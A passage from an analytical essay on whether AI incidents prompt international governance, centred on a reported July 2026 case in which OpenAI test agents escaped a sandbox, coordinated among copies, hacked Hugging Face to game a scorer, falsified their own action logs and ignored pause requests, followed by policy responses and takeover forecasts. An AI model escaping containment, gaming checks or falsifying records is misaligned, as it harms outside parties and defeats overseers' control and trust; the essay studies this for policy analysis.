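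Neither law binds the United States as a whole, let alone China. California can influence the many developers based there, but Trump signed an order in December 2025 that sought to stop states from regulating AI. SB 53 imposes some duties before harm occurs, such as publishing a risk assessment before releasing a new model, but it does not let the state block the release or stop the training. It is a closer fit than SB 243, though it helps more with detecting danger than with preventing it.

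### From Bletchley to the United Nations

International action on extreme risk also began without a disaster. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm, including through problems of control. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Neither the declaration nor the promise was legally binding, although California's SB 53 later made part of the promise law.

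The agreement at Bletchley did not lead to stricter commitments. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. The organisers had renamed the event from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit", and India called its February 2026 summit the "AI Impact Summit". More countries took part as the summits turned to economic opportunity and access to the technology, but they spent less of the discussion on controlling the most advanced systems.

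The only binding treaty on AI is a convention that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. Experts had begun the preparatory work in 2019, so the treaty did not depend on a disaster or on ChatGPT. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but leaves out national security and largely excludes research on unreleased systems. China has not joined. The treaty therefore fails the test of fit on two of the most important conditions.

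In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed on the terms for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue among governments. The first dialogue is planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel could help governments agree on the facts, but Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the UN generally cannot override its members on technology, and that seeking consensus tends to produce the weakest terms everyone can accept.

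They attribute the lack of binding cooperation mainly to the rivalry between the United States and China, but also to weak public institutions. In 2023, Britain promised its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, less than some large AI companies spend in a week. Technology companies also lobby heavily, and their reported spending in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. The EU once hoped other countries would copy its AI rules, as they have copied its rules in other fields, but they have not yet done so.

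Countries also no longer share enough trusted sources of information to agree on what has happened, which could make a shock less useful in prompting international governance than some expect. A government can increase a regulator's budget within weeks of a disaster, but it cannot create trust that quickly, and without trust each side may reject the other's account of what the AI system did.

Wilkinson and colleagues see some countries cooperating around narrower interests, as in Pax Silica, a US-led group that works on secure supply chains for AI and its chips. They cite the analyst Anton Leicht's view that shared economic interests could eventually support a stronger coalition than shared values. Such a group might agree on export controls or common safety tests after a crisis. But China is not a member, so the group's agreements would not bind one of the two leading AI powers.

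## Observation: what followed the AI agent break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This is the closest event so far to a direct test of the expectation that harm will lead to joint control of AI. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to do this, so the event involved misalignment and not just criminal use of AI. OpenAI admitted responsibility within days. The American and Chinese leaders, whose consent any useful treaty would need, met twice in the following four months.

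The events that followed the break-ins are evidence about the first four of the five steps, especially the third (a joint response) and the fourth (a response that restrains misaligned AI). But this is one case, less than five months old, and governments were responding to many other things at the same time. The public record shows what governments announced and in what order, but it contains much less evidence about their reasons. Nobody outside government can yet read what officials told Trump or Xi about the break-ins, whereas historians can read what Kennedy's advisers told him about the test ban.

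### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. These models had fewer safeguards than the versions it sells. It intended most of the agents to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. The test's designers had not realised that some of those 198 tasks had no solution.

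Agents that were stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so found a way to leave each other messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents, at most about 6% of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, used the improvised message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July, roughly 700 of the 1,200 joined an attack on Hugging Face, running commands on dozens of the company's servers and taking a limited amount of private data. Other agents were also breaking further into OpenAI's own research computers until 19 July.

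Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI, the developer, did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had told the police, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and told the public on 21 July. So people attributed the attack to AI, the second of the five steps, almost at once. Identifying the developer took five more days and depended on the developer coming forward.

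### What the investigators found about motive

Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. The agents had worked out a general way to produce correct answers within hours, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI had never switched that check on and they could have submitted the answers they already had.

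The agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. Greenblatt (2026) reported in a summary published a day later that more than 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small trials that were easy to spot. The agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, and their usual target was the scorer. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that learned to alter its records for a scorer could use the same skill on a human investigator.

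These findings support both sides of the dispute over early warning. Rohin Shah expected misaligned systems to try things, do them badly and get caught, and these agents broke into a company because of a check that did not exist. Yudkowsky and Soares expected the early disasters to come from fairly dumb systems and to teach governments little about smarter ones. "Dumb" is a poor description of agents that got through the defences of two technology companies, but they also left 70,000 messages behind, which a system biding its time would not have done.

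Evan Hubinger's worry about copies also looks better founded than it did in 2020. One unreleased OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, and the company's GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%, by Greenblatt's estimate. Copies of the same model that OpenAI meant to keep apart found each other and divided up the work, and one of them gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. But the copies did not all work together. Some read the board, concluded that the project was unethical and left. Others ignored requests to pause and got in each other's way, much as Shah had suggested identical systems might. One agent recognised that it should not harm an outside company and stopped, then resumed after another agent told it to.

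The investigation shows how hard verification would be, even with a willing developer. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it set the scope of the inquiry, which excluded the quality of its safeguards, the extent of the damage and its planned remedies. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that some drafting decisions were influenced by their awareness that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, though they stand by their conclusions. International inspectors would have far less access to a reluctant company in a rival country.

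OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and mostly described how its safeguards had failed, despite its interest in showing that they had held. It disclosed that an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but that nobody had explained the significance of this to the people who later handled the security problem. The company's monitoring of its models' written reasoning was not running on the test. OpenAI says this monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. More reassuringly, OpenAI also reported that the models' tendency to compromise other computers during the test fell more than a hundredfold under the settings that customers use.

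One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the break-ins "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". Others considered them less significant. After the Washington summit in September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) still placed the first AI crisis in the future.

### More disclosures

The break-in was the worst of many incidents. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of others across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic's agents had also escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks. METR asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones to find out what had driven the agents and how training had produced it. When reports on the Hugging Face attack came out in August, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent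 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

On 25 September OpenAI announced that its agents had used two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and data from the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the information was public and that OpenAI found no sign of a compromise. More seriously, the research lab Transluce found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had attempted a crude, unsuccessful hack of the Department of Education's civil rights website. Transluce also found unwanted activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at the websites of five states, though it could not clearly trace some of this activity to OpenAI.

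The failed attack on a civil rights office did little harm, and most of what OpenAI reviewed was ordinary research, with agents looking things up on official sites. The attack matters here because it targeted the government whose agreement a treaty would need. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials had warned in August of such intrusions. The Education Department responded that its database and websites were unaffected. This is a clear example of what Dillon calls a resilient near miss, which people take as proof that they are safe.

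### From the employees' letter to the Washington summit

The first organised response came from employees of AI companies. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Of all the responses, this request is best suited to addressing long-run misalignment risk, because it concerns how companies build powerful systems and involves more than one country, but the employees have no power to enact it.

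OpenAI temporarily paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. Nobody outside the company could require or verify the pause.

In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown across the industry. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Leaders of competing companies rarely ask governments to slow them all down, and their doing so weakens one of the obstacles Birkland found after industrial accidents, an industry united in keeping attention away from the problem. President Trump responded publicly on 14 September by calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

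Ten days later Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which refers throughout to "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms both agreements for China and calls the technology AI. The difference in wording probably doesn't matter to either government now, but it might if they ever had to define in a treaty which systems they were limiting.

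Neither government described the Xi-Trump summit as a turning point for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts saw value in smaller steps, including an agreement on crisis communication between the two militaries. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the issues the leaders left unresolved.

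### November

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) points out that the Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

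A week later California sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times (November 2026). If the state wins, other developers will have a strong financial reason to contain their agents better during testing. But the court can rule only on what OpenAI did, and the case could take years.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to discuss how to test advanced models before release and how to keep people in command of the technology (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This expected agenda covered only modest guardrails, but it did address unreleased models.

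After the meeting, Bessent instead emphasised military AI, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says both that a human should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second version would leave many decisions to machines, since a drone choosing a single target is hardly a major action. The interview is also weak evidence of what the presidents agreed.

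Even a clear rule of this kind would cover only some of the risk. If both armies obeyed it, it would keep a misaligned system from starting a war by itself, which is a worthwhile protection. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested on a company's research computers. They were not weapons and had no connection with any army, so the rule would not have covered them.

Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it leads the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Both proposals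 are broad enough to include rules on misaligned AI, but they are at an early stage and governments could still drop such rules.

The European Commission may be the first to use legal powers across borders. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters (December 2026), after both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The AI Act already lets the Commission examine such models and fine their developers. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the act's research exemption covers tests like these. If they are right, the act covers models that companies sell but not the kind of testing during which the July agents escaped.

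| International response | Parties | Binding? | Verification | Fit with misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel, September | United States, China | No treaty | None announced | Low: it starts after an incident |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries, ten companies | No | Outside testing "where appropriate" | Partial, but neither leading AI power signed |
| Exchange on testing models, planned for Shenzhen | United States, China | No | None | Partial: it covers models before release but limits nothing |
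| Human control of military AI, 19 November | United States, China | No published treaty | None announced | Low: it covers the use of AI by armies |
| Guterres's framework, 23 November | All UN members, if they agree | Not yet drafted | Independent oversight proposed | Depends on the terms |
| Manchester Compact, 30 November | G20 members, if they agree | Not yet drafted | Independent checks proposed | Depends on the terms |
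| EU investigations, planned for December | European Commission, two American companies | Yes, under existing EU law | The Commission can examine models | Fairly high, unless the research exemption applies |

The responses that involve both the United States and China bind neither country. The only response with legal force comes from the EU, which plans to investigate two companies based elsewhere. None of these responses requires developers to get permission before training a more powerful system.

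### The incident channel and the 1963 hotline

The headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the new channel to a nuclear hotline, which is fair in some ways. In both cases, two rivals wanted to stop an accident from turning into a conflict. Both agreements also came quickly, the hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis and the AI channel about nine weeks after OpenAI's admission. An incident channel could deal with one of the dangers a shared institution is meant to handle. If an American company's agents had spent that week in July inside a Chinese bank's systems, Beijing might well have taken it for an attack by the American government, and a quick, credible explanation could have prevented retaliation.

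The 1963 hotline agreement, however, specified the cables, the radio link and the route they would take, and the line was working by the end of that summer. The two statements on the AI channel do not say who will answer it, what counts as an incident or how soon a government must report one. It is unclear, for example, whether a failed hack of a civil rights website would qualify. If every incident qualified, the officials receiving the messages would soon stop reading them, but a channel reserved for disasters would not have been used in July.

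A larger difference is that Kennedy and Khrushchev commanded the weapons they needed to talk about, whereas the American government did not command OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until 20 July. Before then, an American official with a direct line to Beijing could have reported only that an AI agent of unknown origin had broken into a company. In such a case, the channel would help only if companies detected an escape within hours and had to tell their government at once.

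The notification convention that followed Chernobyl is a closer parallel to the AI channel than the hotline is. The AI channel took less than half as long to agree as the convention did, but it creates no legal duty, whereas the convention does. The test ban followed the hotline within two months only because diplomats had spent years preparing it, and neither Washington nor Beijing has a comparable draft on AI.

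### Pressure in the other direction

On 16 November, in the week of the Shenzhen summit, the United States also tightened its controls on China's access to advanced chips. The new steps covered chips in foreign data centres whose computing power Chinese organisations can rent. In the interview where he praised the agreement on military AI, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. He thought the competition would not affect the agreement on human control. He may be right about that agreement, since a country can keep a human in charge of a missile without losing its lead in AI, but it would lose that lead under an agreement to train models more slowly.

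Chip controls partly suit the problem of misalignment, because they restrict development before any harm occurs. Several of the researchers who look to nuclear history for lessons also think that chips offer the best hope of verification. But the United States is imposing the controls on China without its agreement. Bessent mentioned that China has ordered few of the chips it is still allowed to buy, as it tries to build its own supply. If it succeeds, chips will no longer come only from the few suppliers that might have made a future agreement enforceable.

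Open models, whose weights anybody can download, have a similar effect. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing using them to court the rest of the world while it talks to Washington about risk. There is a serious case for open models, because they give smaller countries access to the technology without dependence on a few American companies and let outside researchers study a model without asking its developer. But they have a severe drawback if a model is misaligned. When OpenAI's agents misbehaved, the company could stop the test and lock away the weights of the model responsible. Nobody can do that with a model that a million people have downloaded, and no company would see what the copies were doing. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

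When President Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Since calling the danger a hoax, he had changed his tone much more than what he was prepared to sign. His adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's later plan for legislation on the most advanced AI as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

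### How much did the break-ins cause?

The United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI safety before the July break-ins. The dates therefore do not support the story that alarm over the escaped agents led the two countries to an agreement by September. Their leaders agreed to the talks at a summit in Beijing in May, as *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported on 11 July, the day the attack on Hugging Face began and ten days before the public learned who was behind it. Joe Biden's officials had held a similar meeting with China in Geneva in 2024. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI's admission, reporters asked a Chinese spokesman about Trump's remark that the two leaders would discuss AI. He answered that China was willing to carry out what they had already agreed, according to *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus*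 (Global Times, 2026).

The published texts do not attribute the channel to the break-ins either. The passages on AI in the two September statements mention risks, benefits and incidents only in general terms. A longer Chinese account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), says Xi insisted that people must keep AI under their control and urged both countries to prevent its "misuse and abuse". The danger named most clearly is therefore misuse by people, which the July agents did not illustrate. The news about American government websites cannot have prompted the channel, because OpenAI released it the day after the leaders met. Kelly and colleagues add that American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the two presidents met.

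The official text's silence about the break-ins is only weak evidence that they had no influence, because neither government had much reason to mention them. The United States would have been drawing attention to a leading American company's loss of control over its own product, and China would not have insisted if it wanted a friendly summit. There is also slight evidence that the break-ins mattered. Reports of the May agreement describe talks about AI safety, while the September agreement adds a channel for *incidents*, and the summer's most famous AI incident probably had something to do with that addition. My guess is that the dialogue would have happened anyway and the break-ins helped add the channel, but only the governments' own papers could show whether this is right.

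Some of the other responses are clearly linked to the break-ins. California's lawsuit is about the attack, and the Commission's planned investigations are about agents that got out of test environments. OpenAI says it changed its training and security because of both the incident and the abilities of its next model. Without the break-ins, the lawsuit and much of the extra security would not exist.

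It is harder to tell whether the break-ins prompted the calls for a slowdown. The employees published their letter a week after OpenAI's admission, which is little time to draft a text and collect 1,100 signatures from people at rival companies, so some of the organising may have started earlier. The letter was about AI that automates AI research, which already worried them for other reasons. Guterres was building on a scientific panel and a dialogue that the UN had agreed to in 2025. Burnham warned of AI that improves itself without human direction, and Britain's turn to lead the G20 gave him an opportunity to act on that concern. As for Shenzhen, Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that idea could have been extended to other military decisions without the break-ins.

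This is roughly what Kingdon's theory predicts. The break-ins had the most effect where someone already had a way to act, such as a state attorney general with the power to sue or diplomats with a summit scheduled. Where nobody had a finished proposal, people called for one. The break-ins led to the least international action on how developers train and test their most capable models, which is the subject they revealed most about.

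### A first stage, or a warning absorbed

An optimist would see progress in this record. The United States and China, which spent 2025 in a trade war, now have a standing dialogue on AI. Its agenda has included testing models before release, which bears more directly on the development of dangerous systems than anything in the Bletchley declaration. In the Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, said that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". If so, the two countries are acquiring an institution through which to negotiate, which the study of past warning shots found was the most useful thing to have before a crisis. The Montreal Protocol also grew from a general convention that set no limits. The dialogue followed an event that killed nobody and that most people will forget.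 On this view, it is unreasonable to expect a treaty after four months, and if a worse event happened, the channel would already be open and the officials would already know each other.

A pessimist would answer that neither government has given anything up. Both wanted to avoid being attacked by mistake and were content to say that humans should be in charge, but neither has agreed to train even one fewer model. Downs and colleagues would call these commitments shallow. Meanwhile, the break-ins are being treated as one company's negligence, for a California court to deal with, and as a reason to improve the security of test environments. Critics of warning shots describe incidents being absorbed in this way. An incident channel also doesn't make the next step cheaper, the way each round of cuts did under the Montreal Protocol.

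Both accounts fit what has happened so far, because governments would probably have taken these steps in either case. For example, someone might start by thinking there is a 30% chance that the two governments are moving towards real limits on AI. If governments that are serious about limits would set up an incident channel 90% of the time, and governments that only want to look responsible would do it 60% of the time, seeing the channel should raise that estimate to about 39%. A step that demands more of governments would be much stronger evidence. If serious governments would admit each other's inspectors to a training site 20% of the time, and the others only 1% of the time, seeing that happen would raise the estimate from 30% to about 90%.

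The record is therefore weaker evidence against the prospect of joint control than pessimists think, because even governments that were serious about it would usually have made no real sacrifice within four months. It does count against the stronger claim that the event itself would break the deadlock. The break-ins were an early, public and undisputed case of misaligned behaviour, yet the positions that Wilkinson and colleagues described in March 2026 were still recognisable in November. The United States would not bind its companies, and China had not offered to let anyone inspect its models.

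One sign to look for next would be the two governments publishing a definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting one. Another would be a US rule requiring American developers to report an escape to the government within hours, because without one Washington would have little to put into the channel. A third would be the two governments turning their exchange on testing into tests that experts from both sides can watch. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but AsiaOne lists import duties and the tariff truce as the unfinished business for that meeting.

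## Forecasts: could an agreement come in time?

By December 2026, the July break-ins had led to an incident channel and several proposals, but no limits on how companies develop AI. Whether limits could still come in time depends on how long governments take to respond to a shock with legally binding rules, and how soon somebody builds AI that could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

The time from a shock to a treaty entering into force has varied widely. The notification convention after Chernobyl took six months, and the Montreal Protocol, in force from January 1989, took about 3.6 years. The Pandemic Agreement will take more than seven years just to reach the signing stage.

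Only forecasts are available for the second clock, and they bear on the fifth step, timing. They show how much informed people disagree and which assumptions divide them. Nobody can check their accuracy until the dates have passed, and several forecasters changed their minds during 2026.

### How soon, and how they know

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if developers did not deliberately slow down. A company using only such a system for research would do better than one employing the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

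Their main evidence was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then extended several trends, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and got dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their full model also counts the further speed-up as AI improves itself. Its median date was February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched METR's figure.

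Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. Their August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), had combined three measures: how much AI speeds up programming, how much AI companies earn, and the length of the programming tasks AI can complete. That spring, Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasts that shift this much in a few months could also shift back to later dates.

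Tadepalli (2026, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*) first endorsed METR's findings and then had doubts. Anthropic may have sped up partly because it gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which any company would do if AI made its researchers more productive. He also distrusts the informal staff polls in which researchers reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question about this trade-off, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which he calculates is consistent with a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

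His other objection would hold even if METR were right. Automating AI research may not quickly lead to AI that outperforms experts at everything, because other fields may need data that nobody can collect inside a computer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raises a related doubt about whether better software on the same chips could produce a decade of progress in months. His median date for full automation is 2040. In the same conversation, Kokotajlo puts the chance of such runaway improvement within three years above 50%.

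Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within a year at around 10%, and "significantly more" if developers race ahead without precautions (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This is one of the few estimates of a takeover itself rather than just a capability. Christiano, whose 2019 article brought the phrase "warning shot" into AI safety, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but spoke as a private citizen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that forecasts should have shortened but thinks some people are overreacting. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives an estimate from earlier in the year that had nearly doubled from about 15%, though the researcher who made it calls it unstable.

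| Forecaster | Event | Chance | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 | 35–65% | Trends, a model and judgement |
| Christiano, in Patel | Superintelligence within a year | About 33% | Judgement |
| Christiano, in Patel | AI takeover within a year | About 10% | Judgement |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Under 50% | Judgement |
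| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | Just under 30% | Judgement |
| Erdil, in Patel | Runaway software improvement within three years | 10–20% | Judgement |

These people read each other's work, and many of them reacted to the same METR report, so the six rows in the table are not fully independent evidence. Larger panels react more slowly. The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) closed on 11 May, before the break-ins and METR's report.

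Far fewer people have tried to forecast a treaty, and there seems to be no prominent 2026 forecast of whether or when the United States and China will sign a binding agreement on AI. The closest question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model, which one government could do alone. Chatham House comes nearest to giving a date. It describes globally agreed, binding action to stop autonomous systems from escalating a crisis as "decades away at best", but it gives no method for this judgement, and two governments could probably agree sooner than 190 could.

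### Setting the clocks side by side

If a sufficiently alarming shock happened today and the yearly risk in each forecast stayed constant, Christiano's figure would imply a (2/3)^*t* chance that superintelligence had not arrived *t* years later. The table shows the same calculation for the middle of the AI Futures Project's range and the top of Erdil's, using three historical delays.

| Forecast | Six months (Chernobyl notification) | 3.6 years (Montreal Protocol) | Seven years (Pandemic Agreement) |
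|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: 50% before 2028 | 74% | 11% | 1% |
| Christiano: 33% within a year | 82% | 23% | 6% |
| Erdil: 20% within three years | 96% | 77% | 59% |

An agreement reached as quickly as the Chernobyl convention would probably come in time on any of these forecasts, but that convention only obliged states to report accidents. Whether an agreement reached at the speed of the Montreal Protocol would come in time depends almost entirely on whose forecast is right. The constant rate probably makes the longer delays look worse than they should in the first two rows, because if AI research had not taken off by 2029, these forecasters would presumably conclude that something was holding it back.

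The forecasts also mostly concern capabilities, and the deadline for an agreement may not be when a capability arrives. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until a system can do something from the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. If an agreement only had to come before a takeover, and the risk of takeover were Christiano's 10% every year, a treaty that took 3.6 years would have a 68% chance of coming first. But a treaty that limits training has to be in force before a developer trains the dangerous model, so its deadline may come before the capability does.

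The AI Futures Project assumes that AI development proceeds as fast as technically possible, so its forecast dates leave out any slowdown that a warning might cause, even before governments sign an agreement.

### Multiplying the five steps

Timing is only one of the five steps. If each step has a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, a single warning has about a 17% chance of leading to a useful agreement in time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). With four independent warnings, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 52% (1 − 0.83⁴).

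Warnings are not independent, though. Suppose the 70% for a joint response is the chance that Washington and Beijing are willing to deal with each other at all, and that their willingness doesn't change from one warning to the next. Four warnings then give a 47% chance of an agreement. If their willingness to accept limits on development is also fixed from the start, the chance falls to 40%. If every obstacle is permanent, the later warnings add nothing and the chance stays at 17%. Repeated warnings could even lower the chance, because each break-in is less surprising than the last.

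Later warnings also leave less time to act. If the chance of acting in time is 70% after the first warning, then 50%, 30% and 10% after the next three, the chance that at least one of four otherwise independent warnings leads to an agreement in time is 34%. It would be 52% if the chance of acting in time stayed at 70%. The 34% falls to 32% if the two governments' willingness to deal with each other is also treated as fixed across all four warnings.

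If all five steps have a 70% chance, raising any one of them to 90% lifts the chance that a single warning succeeds from 17% to 22%. The record since July suggests that the chances are less equal. People noticed the break-ins and blamed AI within days, but the responses that followed did not bind both powers or limit development. For illustration, if the first two steps have a 90% chance each, a joint response 40%, a response that restrains misaligned AI 30%, and timing 40%, a single warning succeeds about 4% of the time.

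| Change | Chance for one warning |
|---|---|
| None | 3.9% |
| Visible harm or attribution becomes certain | 4.3% |
| Joint response rises from 40% to 60% | 5.8% |
| Restraint of misaligned AI rises from 30% to 50% | 6.5% |
| Timing rises from 40% to 60% | 5.8% |

Raising a step's probability by a given amount helps most at the weakest step. Making harms more visible, as people hope a disaster will, helps least because that step is already likely to succeed. The weakest step depends on the forecast. Under the AI Futures Project's forecast, a treaty as slow as the Montreal Protocol has an 11% chance of coming in time. Timing is then the weakest step, and raising its probability by 20 percentage points would nearly triple the overall chance of success. With Erdil's 77%, governments have time, and the content of the agreement matters most.

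### Carlsmith's estimate and the sceptics' price

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a well-known calculation of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he made public in 2021. He broke the danger up to 2070 into six steps, each conditional on the ones before:

- a 65% chance that powerful AI systems able to plan strategically become feasible;
- an 80% chance of strong incentives to build them;
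- a 40% chance that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive;
- a 65% chance that some of them seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage;
- a 40% chance that this grows until nearly everybody has permanently lost power;
- a 95% chance that such a loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

The first four probabilities multiply to 13.5%, and all six to about 5%. The fifth matters here. Carlsmith thought that if misaligned AI did a trillion dollars of damage, there was still a 60% chance that humans would not permanently lose control. That estimate relies heavily on people correcting course after a disaster.

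Carlsmith's 60% includes outcomes that need no treaty, such as a company fixing its models, one government shutting them down, or the systems turning out to be too weak to win. It also applies only after damage on a scale that nothing in 2026 has approached. In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his overall risk estimate to more than 10% but did not say which steps had changed. If the whole increase came from the fifth step, that step's probability would have risen from 40% to about 78%, leaving little confidence in correction, but shorter timelines could equally explain the increase. His figures are now out of date because they spread over half a century a risk that some forecasters place in the next few years.

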